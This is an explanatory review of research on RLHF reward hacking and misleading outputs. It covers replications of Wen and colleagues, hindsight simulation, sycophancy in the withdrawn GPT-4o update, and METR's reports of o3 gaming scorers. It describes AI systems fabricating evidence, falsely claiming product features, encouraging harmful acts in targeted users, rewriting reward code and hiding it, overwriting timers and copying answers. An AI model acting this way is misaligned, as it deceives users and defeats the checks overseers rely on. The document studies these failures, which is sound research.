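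Wen and colleagues recruited 35 freelancers to judge question answering and 10 students with Python experience to judge programming. The freelancers were all native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers had used a practice round to drop candidates who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. The freelancers had 3 minutes per question and could read the whole passage. The students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

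### What the evaluators approved

Evaluators rated, in steps of 25 percent, how confident they were that each output was correct, and any rating above 50 percent counted as approval. Approval rose under all three rewards, but Wen and colleagues found that correctness barely increased.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
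|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so the two figures in each row cover the same questions.

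The freelancers were struggling even before RLHF. Their error rate was above 40 percent, while random guessing between two options would give 50 percent. At a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, an average passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so in 3 minutes they could read a fifth of it. For the rest, they had to search the text or trust the argument.

The task-specific reward apparently also made correct answers harder to recognise. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself raise approval by 12 points. Approval rose by only 6 points, which suggests that evaluators rejected more correct answers than before.

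Error rates rose for 71 percent of the evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76 percent under the general one and 90 percent in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because only ten people took part. The evaluators also didn't make less effort with the trained model. The freelancers used their full 3 minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

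Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was true correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and reported being unsure, because this reward did not depend on how well the model argued. The persuasive errors therefore came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

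### How wrong answers persuaded

One question asked what happens when funds move to open-access journals. The starting model and the trained model chose the same wrong option. The starting model defended it with vague remarks about publishers' savings, while the trained model used what looked like quotations, full of figures for the economic benefits to Britain, America and Australia. An evaluator agreed with the trained model because of these statistics, which Wen and colleagues say it had fabricated. Both models tended to invent evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer.

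The trained model also quoted real sentences that didn't support its choice. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. When the trained model confused cause and effect, the mistake was harder to spot.

In programming, evaluators usually wrote three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them, while the starting model's typically failed the first. In one case the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the official tests and the starting model's passed 58.3 percent, yet the evaluator caught only the starting model's mistake, a visible error in a clearly separate function. The trained model's nested loops and conditions were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on tests instead, and the program passed them all.

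The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators often look for first because they are quick to find. For example, on a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the starting model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger. On the RLHF models, the probe did little better than chance, probably because a model trained to write bad code on cue has some internal sign that it is doing so, while a model that wrote a plausible program may have no sign that the program is wrong.

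### What the reward model and the policy could read

Chandna and colleagues had originally planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the published code on the reading task with the general reward model, they got the reported pattern, with a rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But about 98 percent of a trained model's answers were the same letter, always A in some runs and always B in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5 percent of the time. A policy that picks the same letter whatever the question is not reading the passage to any purpose, so they looked for the cause and found several problems:

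1. **The reward models did not receive the passage.** While the policy was training, both reward models scored its answers from the question, the two options and the argument alone. The task-specific reward model had also learned without the passage.
2. **The policy received only the start of the passage.** The code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and uncut versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the cut ones lacked the information needed to settle the answer.
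3. **The programming task also had tight limits.** The code cut problem descriptions off after 384 tokens, which affected 30 to 35 percent of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged denser code, which people find harder to read.

GPT-4o's estimate for the cut passages is plausible. The limit leaves less than a tenth of an average passage, and the relevant part can be anywhere in it. In *QuALITY* (2021), people judged that 81.3 percent of the hard questions and 73.9 percent of the easy ones need at least a long paragraph or two of the passage. With the full text, GPT-4o answered 92 to 95 percent of the questions correctly.

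Shortening the passages left the policy little to gain from reading them. If it correctly answered the 12 percent of questions that were solvable and guessed the rest, it would be right 56 percent of the time, and Chandna and colleagues put the original starting model at about 52 percent. The 56 percent ceiling isn't exact, because the wording of the options may also give away some answers. That could be how accuracy rose in the control with the correct reward, which presumably used the same shortened passages. The control also suggests that shortening the passages was not enough to make the model misleading. That also required a reward that favoured good arguments with no means of checking them.

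People in different parts of the experiment had different access to the passage as well:

| Reader | Share of the passage | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People who settled the correct answers | All | None |
| People whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model | Not all | None |
| Both reward models, when scoring the policy | None | Does not apply |
| Policy during training | At most the first 482 tokens | Does not apply |
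| The 35 evaluators | All | 3 minutes |

Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they complain that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues list the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage. However, they also omit the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand. The main text doesn't clarify this.

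### The corrected run

To test whether the restrictions mattered, Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task with the general reward model and made three changes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000. They also rewrote the instructions. The policy now had to reason before choosing an option, and the reward model was shown which quotations matched the passage word for word.

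Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent (from 36 to 70 in the training curves), whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52 to about 50. The reward also rose, so measured and true performance improved together, contrary to the original finding. One would hope for this from a reward model that can check an answer against the text.

Chandna and colleagues had made the three changes at once, so they ran another experiment to separate their effects. They kept the new model and instructions but withheld the passage from the reward model again and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the text produced most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had already disappeared.

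That result conflicts with their summary, where they attribute the hacking in simulation entirely to the missing and shortened passages. If that were right, the hacking should have returned when they restored those restrictions. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have contributed, but they did not test the two separately. They reasonably take this as a further sign that the original result is fragile. The disagreement is also partly about the definition of reward hacking. If true performance only has to stall, a rising reward with accuracy stuck near chance would still count.

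Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reward model, the programming task or any of the human evaluations. Their computing budget was small, and one run took about three days on eight expensive processors. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it was never given the passage either. Their case is weaker for programming, where most problem descriptions fitted within the limit, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of that effect.

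The corrected run included no human evaluations, so it also doesn't show how convincing the new model's errors on the reading task were. The model was still wrong 28 percent of the time, and a model's remaining mistakes can become harder to catch even as it becomes more accurate.

### The reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the reward models' flaws part of the design, because realistic human evaluation involves limited information and shortened text. The team's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in an earlier study of AI debate had not read the whole passage either. In a longer reply, the original team argued that people in a hurry can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for them. The team added that reinforcement learning software commonly shortens text, and that many companies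 can't afford to train on long inputs. The team had never instructed a model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded one for doing so.

The last point is correct. Giving a model an imperfect reward is different from ordering it to mislead, and the difference matters because every RLHF system has an imperfect reward. The other points are less convincing. The judges in the debate study had other help, including a tool that showed whether quotations were genuine, so inventing a quotation carried a risk there that it did not carry here. Shortening the passage for the policy makes its task nearly impossible and has nothing to do with hurried evaluators. Few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text it can't see. In its reply, the original team also called the work a model organism, meaning a failure that researchers set up on purpose to study. That description is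 fair, but it conflicts with the paper's claim to have found a failure that arises from standard practice.

### Missing text and missing time

A reward model that lacks the passage is a case of partial observation. Suppose that in its training data, arguments with a precise quotation support the correct option 80 percent of the time, and other arguments do so 50 percent of the time. Without the passage, the most accurate scores it can give them are 0.8 and 0.5. It can't tell an invented quotation from a real one, so it scores both 0.8, and the policy gains 0.3 by inventing a quotation for whichever option it happened to pick. Soon every argument contains a quotation and the policy is only guessing at the options, but the score is still 0.8. The installer's evaluator made the same kind of mistake about silent logs, since its belief about them was accurate until the policy began to exploit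 it.

Whether people also lacked information depends on the reward model. Chatbot Arena users wrote their own prompts and saw both answers, so no passage was missing from their comparisons. The researchers then used the resulting reward model on questions about a text it never received. This is partial observation by the reward model alone, and the developer can fix it by supplying the text. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had not read the whole passage, which is closer to the situation that Lang and colleagues analyse. Giving this reward model the passage afterwards would not by itself correct mistakes in those people's verdicts.

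The 35 evaluators had the passage but too little time to use it, which Casper and colleagues would call effective partial observability. Lacking time and lacking the passage can lead to the same wrong verdict, but they give the policy different incentives. Suppose an evaluator approves an answer 40 percent of the time if it has no quotation, 70 percent if it has an invented quotation that nobody checks, and never if a check exposes the invention. The policy then gains from inventing quotations only if evaluators check fewer than three in seven, or about 43 percent. An evaluator with 3 minutes checks some of them, but a reward model without the passage can't check any, so it can't discourage invention. Removing the passage to imitate a shortage of time therefore exaggerates the problem.

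A shortage of time is in one respect worse than a missing passage, because what the policy writes can affect how much an evaluator can check in 10 minutes, but not whether a reward model has the passage. The students who couldn't follow the trained model's code spent their time writing tests, which the wrong programs could often pass. A policy can thus learn to produce work that takes longer to check, and the evaluator then misses more of it.

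It is less clear how many of the evaluators' mistakes the time limit caused. The untimed readers who settled the correct answers had the same passages, so people can judge these questions when they have time to read. The freelancers' errors therefore seem to come more from missing parts of the passage than from a lack of competence. But Wen and colleagues did not show the trained model's arguments to evaluators without a time limit, and a fluent argument might mislead a careful reader too. In the programming task, the students could see the whole program and run it. They lacked the right test, and finding an input that breaks a mostly sound program can be hard even with plenty of time.

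### What survives

Chandna and colleagues neither repeated nor refuted the human results, so those results stand. People with the passage in front of them approved far more of the trained models' wrong answers. What the policy learned from a reward model that couldn't check anything also worked on people who could have checked but had little time. This was not inevitable, even with a badly flawed reward model, because the policy might have learned tricks that work only on the reward model and that any person would reject at a glance. Wen and colleagues point out that errors evaluators miss are more dangerous than obvious ones, because developers who look over a few examples may miss them too.

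The evidence no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect in question answering. Both of the original reading experiments withheld the passage from the reward model, and in the only setting that anyone has corrected, accuracy rose substantially. The 24-point rises in false positives are therefore poor estimates of what a sensible developer should expect. The programming result is more reliable because the policy saw the full problem in most cases, but it rests on ten evaluators and a reward from two automatic tests. It shows that optimizing against a weak imitation of human checking can make the human checking fail too.

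Chandna and colleagues call it "clearly true" in theory that optimizing for human feedback rewards misleading people, and they accept that it has happened in deployed products trained on users' ratings. But they question how strongly this incentive operates when developers pay annotators to judge answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. In that study, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80 percent, and it also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language more common in a test about product recommendations. The study counted misleading phrases, which doesn't show whether evaluators with more information or time would have rated the answers differently.

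An experiment could settle most of the remaining dispute. Researchers would train two policies, the first with a reward model that has the passage and the second with one that lacks it. They would give both policies the full text and show their wrong answers to people with and without a time limit. If the first policy's errors still fooled hurried readers more often than the starting model's errors did, a shortage of time would be enough to cause the problem. If not, most of the original effect on the reading task came from the passage missing from the reward model's input.

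## Assistants rated before the outcome is known

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy usually rates the answer before the television arrives. More time with the conversation wouldn't help them much, because it doesn't show how the purchase turns out. *RLHS*, first released in January 2025 and published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026, argues that early ratings reward an assistant for raising people's hopes. It proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate the assistant.

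The argument rests on the assumption that people rate advice by how they expect things to turn out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly claims that people judge unfinished episodes by imagining how they are likely to end. If so, an assistant that can influence what raters expect can also influence its own reward.

### A shop where only the chatbot can read the label

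The main test in *RLHS* is a simulated online shop. Each product has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The customer sees three products, and in some versions their prices, but never their features. The chatbot sees all the features except those left out of the product description. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, which the chatbot learns only from the conversation. The researchers built two more tasks on the same pattern, for restaurants and online courses.

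The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer. It questioned the chatbot, bought one of the three products or nothing, and judged which of two shops had served it better. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each of two smaller chatbots, one based on Llama 2 and the other on Llama 3. They tried both DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

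As a check on the simulated customer, 30 people saw each of ten scenarios, and the model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that agrees with the majority in only three out of four scenarios on average would still have about a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten.

Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbots to make false claims. In one scenario, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. Two models, priced at $1,807 and $1,475, could do this. A third cost $953, and its description did not mention 3D. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought the cheapest. A chatbot trained with hindsight pointed out that the third model's description did not mention 3D and recommended the $1,475 model.

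### Rating after a simulated outcome

Hindsight simulation adds two steps between the conversation and the rating:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A world model, which here is another language model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The evaluator considers the outcome together with the conversation and gives a verdict.
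5. An ordinary training method fits the chatbot to these verdicts.

With "partial hindsight", the evaluator learns only about the product the customer bought. With "oracle hindsight", the evaluator receives the full set of outcome information. These are the results for Llama 2 with partial hindsight, where true utility measures how good the customer's decision really was:

| Training method | Evaluator's verdict came | Satisfaction (normalised) | True utility |
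|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before any outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before any outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The researchers say satisfaction was still high after hindsight training, although it fell by more than half on this scale. The change in true utility matters more. Only the evaluator's information changed, so the comparison is close to an ideal test of whether missing information caused the failure. The main limitation is that a language model gave all the feedback.

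Some of the effect carried over to other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, training with immediate feedback lowered Llama 3's question-answering accuracy from 57 to 50 percent, the same as guessing. With hindsight training, accuracy was 58 percent. The differences were much smaller on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user.

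### Why the simulation can be wrong and still help

Suppose the description of a television omits its resolution, and 30 percent of such televisions have 8K. Buying one is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so they buy nothing and get 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K, and this makes the customer 90 percent sure, the customer buys it and expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An immediate rating therefore favours the unfounded claim, even though buying the television is still worth −0.4 on average.

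If a world model without access to the conversation assigns 8K a probability of q, the simulated value of buying averages 2q − 1, so the honest answer scores higher whenever q is below one half. An estimate of 45 percent instead of 30 would still favour the honest answer. A bolder claim might make the customer more confident, but it can't raise q.

*RLHS* states the difference with two averages:

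foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's belief after the conversation

expected hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's belief

Here s is the state of the world and z is the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends. EU(s, z) is the customer's expected total reward if the world is in state s and they act on z. The conversation affects both values by influencing what the customer buys, but it affects how good the purchase seems only in the foresight value.

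Like the observed return of Lang and colleagues, the foresight value averages true value over an evaluator's belief. In the shop example, the customer also acts on that belief. Hiding an error message did not make CUDA fail more often, but a false claim about a television causes the customer to make a purchase they would otherwise have avoided.

### What the theorem covers

The formal result concerns an evaluator who sees the first N steps after the conversation. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, that each step multiplies the value of later rewards by γ, which is below 1, and that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational. Stopping after N steps then changes the difference in return between two episodes by at most

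γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. If the true difference is 2 and β = 1, an evaluator who sees 50 steps picks the better episode between 87.6 and 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for one who sees everything. The proof consists of adding up the largest possible rewards after step N.

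The theorem therefore limits the harm from stopping too early, but it has no term for errors in the simulated outcome. According to the paper's abstract, the result holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. That claim rests on the argument about separate beliefs, not on the theorem. As with MCVL's estimates in the gridworlds, errors of at most ε would still let the simulation correctly rank any two policies whose true values differ by more than 2ε.

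A biased simulator can get the ranking wrong. The researchers argue that a chatbot has no incentive to manipulate the simulator's mistakes, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. But the chatbot can still steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates. If q were 0.6 for the television above, the false claim would earn 0.2 and honesty would earn 0, so training would favour the claim even though the purchase still loses 0.4 on average. Random errors tend to average out across simulations, but the policy can learn to exploit a consistent one. For instance, a simulation that always ends on delivery day would overrate televisions that break after a year.

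The world model also has to make its predictions without seeing the chatbot's sales conversation with the customer. If its prompt included that conversation, a confident claim about 8K could distort the predictions as well as mislead the customer.

In the shop task, a fairly weak simulator was enough to make true utility positive under PPO. True utility was 0.12 with the 7-billion-parameter model behind the chatbot as the simulator, 0.18 with a 70-billion-parameter model, and −0.71 without a simulator. But this task is unusually easy to simulate, because the central question is whether a product meets a stated requirement.

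Partial hindsight also left a cheaper option hidden. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. The chatbot's data listed such racks on models costing $950 and $770, and left them unspecified on a third at $584. After training with partial hindsight, the chatbot said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The customer would find that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but would never learn that they could have saved $180. The researchers describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's statement was also false. They explain that the evaluator has no observations of the products the customer didn't buy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that people judge decisions partly by comparing them with the alternatives, but an evaluator can do this only if they know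 what the alternatives were.

### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers also tested two versions of the Llama 3 chatbot with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. Participants then rated the service, and buyers found out afterward whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Their choices gave the regret rate.

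| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The same people rated the same conversations with the first chatbot more than a point lower once buyers knew what they had bought. So their first ratings were too high because they lacked a fact, not because they could not judge it.

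The television already lacked 8K when the customer gave the first rating, and the chatbot could have looked this up in its product data. The experiment is therefore closer to the partial observation that Lang and colleagues study than *RLHS*'s emphasis on prediction suggests. Advice on whether a course will lead to a job would test prediction more directly, because neither the assistant nor the world model could look up the answer.

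In the first row of the table, people's immediate ratings of the two chatbots differ by only 0.05 points, well within the margin of error for groups of 100. Real shoppers failed to penalise the misleading chatbot, but the study gives no evidence that they preferred it. The simulated customers had compared two shops directly, and people might have shown a clearer preference if they had done the same.

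The stakes were also imaginary, and participants chose from a short menu of questions with prepared chatbot answers. The study used only ten shopping scenarios for its 200 participants. No group used the chatbot as it was before either kind of training, so it is unclear how much of the poor result came from immediate feedback.

### Claims without grounds

The same group compared its chatbots with the original models in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. For each shopping scenario, the researchers made three versions, in which the chatbot's data listed the desired feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. They then recorded how often Llama 3 told the customer that the product had the feature:

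| Chatbot's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot's claims depended heavily on the information it had. Afterwards, it usually recommended the feature regardless of the data. Llama 2 changed similarly. As in the other shop experiments, a simulated customer gave the "human" feedback.

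A model could make more false claims because it had become confused about the products. To check this, the researchers asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They defined a "Bullshit Index" as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these beliefs and the chatbot's claims. The index is 0 when the claims match the beliefs perfectly or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, and the beliefs changed less than the claims. Multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of what a model represents internally, but the result suggests that training mainly changed what the chatbot told customers.

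Training also changed how the chatbot misled customers. In one conversation the customer wanted an OLED screen, and the data for two of the televisions did not specify the screen type. The original model's answer included this fact. The trained model's answer instead described those two as potentially offering deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which are selling points of OLED screens. *Machine Bullshit* reports that unverified claims increased by 55.6 percent in the shop and that paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, increased by 57.8 percent. Paltering also became more harmful, as its estimated effect on the customer's utility went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unverified claims barely changed.

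The increases were much smaller outside the shopping scenario. Unverified claims rose by 9.4 percent across a wider set of advice scenarios and by 4.2 percent on political questions. An AI judge labelled the responses, and people who tried the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The table of claims is more reliable than these figures because it is easier to judge whether a chatbot said a product has a feature than whether it was paltering (misleading with true statements).

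### Training on a thumbs-up

Shoppers in these experiments lacked a fact, but users may also approve of a harmful answer when they can see everything relevant in it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already found this with simulated users. They trained a Llama 3 chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, two of which show the contrast well.

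In the first, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. As in the installer example, the user couldn't see the failure, but here the assistant wrote the false report itself. In the second, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some rated it highly for encouraging them. These users could read the whole reply but lacked either good judgement or a view of the consequences. Williams and colleagues accordingly list short-sightedness and limited knowledge of the chatbot's actions as separate sources of bad feedback.

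Even when only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while behaving well with everyone else. Suppose such encouragement raises the average rating by 0.5 among these users and lowers it by 0.5 among the rest. Encouraging everyone would lower the overall average by 0.48, but encouraging only the 2 percent would raise it by 0.01. A developer who looked only at average ratings would barely notice this gain. Training can still pick it up because the chatbot can tell the users apart, just as the gridworld agent could tell when its supervisor was away.

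Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior too, with scores staying the same after training. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic.

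### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Lang and colleagues could cite only a privacy policy that allowed OpenAI to train ChatGPT on users' ratings. In spring 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it did so, when it explained why it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

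The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. It published neither the weights of the different rewards nor a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

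OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. A small trial with real users also went well, but it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly repeated the measure that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

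OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This fits the argument for hindsight when the model urges someone into an impulsive decision, because the user can't yet see what the advice leads to and might rate it differently a month later. Simulating the outcome could help in principle. However, simulating the effects of quitting a job is far harder than checking a television's resolution, and a world model with the same tendency to flatter might predict that every bold plan succeeds.

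Plain flattery fits the argument less well. Users could see that the reply praised them, and some may have liked it. Learning the outcome would not necessarily change their rating, so the problem is mostly one of judgement, or of a developer giving too much weight to what pleases people.

Even so, a user who sees a single reply can't tell what the model would have said about a worse idea. Praise for a business plan is useful only if the model would have praised a bad plan less. OpenAI could have tested how much this affected ratings by showing users the model's replies to good and bad plans side by side, then asking them to rate the original answer again. Users who lowered their ratings would have been missing information the first time, while those who still preferred the flattery would not. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a test.

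## Agents that game automated checks

The withdrawn GPT-4o update flattered people who could read every word of the flattery. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had already asked whether a model that learns such an easy way to earn reward goes on to more serious ones. For *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained a language model at Anthropic on a sequence of tasks that could each be gamed:

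1. The model earned more by agreeing with a user's political views.
2. It earned more by flattering the user in a task that also gave it tools.
3. It had a checklist to complete, and earned more by editing the checklist file to mark unfinished items as done. The simulated evaluator did not see the edit.
4. It had access to the code that computed its own reward. The researchers used this task only as a test and did not train the model on it.

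In the last task, the trained model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 percent. In 7 of those 45, it also tried to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 attempts, though the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not stop it.

The researchers built these rewards to be exploited, so the rates are evidence that gaming can spread from one task to another, but not of how often ordinary training contains such a sequence. The tasks also differ in whether the evaluator lacked information. An evaluator who saw the edited checklist would have had a reason to withhold the reward. In the political task, the evaluator had all the relevant information, and the reward favoured agreement.

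### What reaches the checking program

Developers now train agents on many tasks where a program decides whether the work succeeded. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with many of AI's gains in reasoning. The program might run unit tests, as in the programming task of Wen and colleagues. It computes

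R(s) = f(O(s)),

where O(s) is the information it receives about episode s, such as test results and a running time, and f is the rule that turns this information into a score.

Suppose a bad episode earns a high score. If some good episode would have produced the same O, no rule could tell the two apart, and the developer has to give the program more information. If no good episode produces that O, the information is sufficient and the developer has to change the rule, as with the boat that circled in the lagoon. An agent can also tamper with O or f during the episode, as the gridworld agent did with the bucket.

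Unlike the installer's evaluator, a program has no beliefs about what it can't observe. Giving it more information doesn't change its output until somebody writes a rule that uses that information, so the developer usually has to fix the program's inputs and its rules together.

### METR's tests of o3

The nonprofit METR evaluates AI models on software and research tasks that a program scores. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that raised their scores by changing the tests, finding the stored answer or exploiting other loopholes. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

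In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics card. The scorer timed the kernel and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that instead of computing its own. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the graphics card to finish.

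Disabling that command was tampering, and a protected timer would have prevented it. Copying the answer would still have worked, because copying takes almost no time and the output is correct. The scorer could not have distinguished the copy from an excellent kernel without information about where the output came from.

METR counted these cases by task. Its descriptions are brief, so the last column below is partly inference:

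| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Example | Problem with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | Computed the answer in advance and stored it, so the script seemed fast | No information about the earlier work |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | Replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score | Tampering |
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | Overwrote the timer or copied the answer | Tampering, or no information about the answer's origin |
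| Number List Steganography | 6 of 18 | Hid data in an extra attribute attached to a list | No check outside the list's numbers |
| File Recovery | 2 of 6 | Ignored the C template and wrote in Python | No check on the language used |

The first three tasks belong to RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, where o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 percent. The other two belong to HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, where it hacked in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 percent. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring function. Similarly, the agent in the gridworlds knew when its supervisor was absent. But METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and that it used different software to run the agents on the two sets.

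Unlike the boat's agent, o3 could recognise that it was breaking the rules. METR showed it the plan for the kernel hack and asked whether this followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no all ten times. Changing the instructions made little difference. On Optimize LLM Foundry, o3 planned a hack in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 of 20 when told not to cheat, and 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. When the prompt described the work as helping research on Alzheimer's disease, the figure was 14 of 20, a drop that could easily be chance.

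METR probably missed some cases too. It compared two ways of finding hacks in runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method looked for unusually high scores, and the other had a language model read the records. Both methods found the same two hacks. The first also found one that the second missed, and the second found two that the first missed, for a total of five. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. By that estimate, the first method found half of the hacks and the second found two-thirds, though the counts are very small.

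These are also tests of finished models, not training runs. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. The hacking is therefore indirect evidence that training on similar tasks rewarded such behavior.

### Hacking in production training

For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic released in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products. Nobody had designed these tasks as traps, which answers part of the objection to *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. But the researchers chose tasks they knew could be hacked, and taught the model about possible hacks beforehand, through specially written documents or instructions in the prompt.

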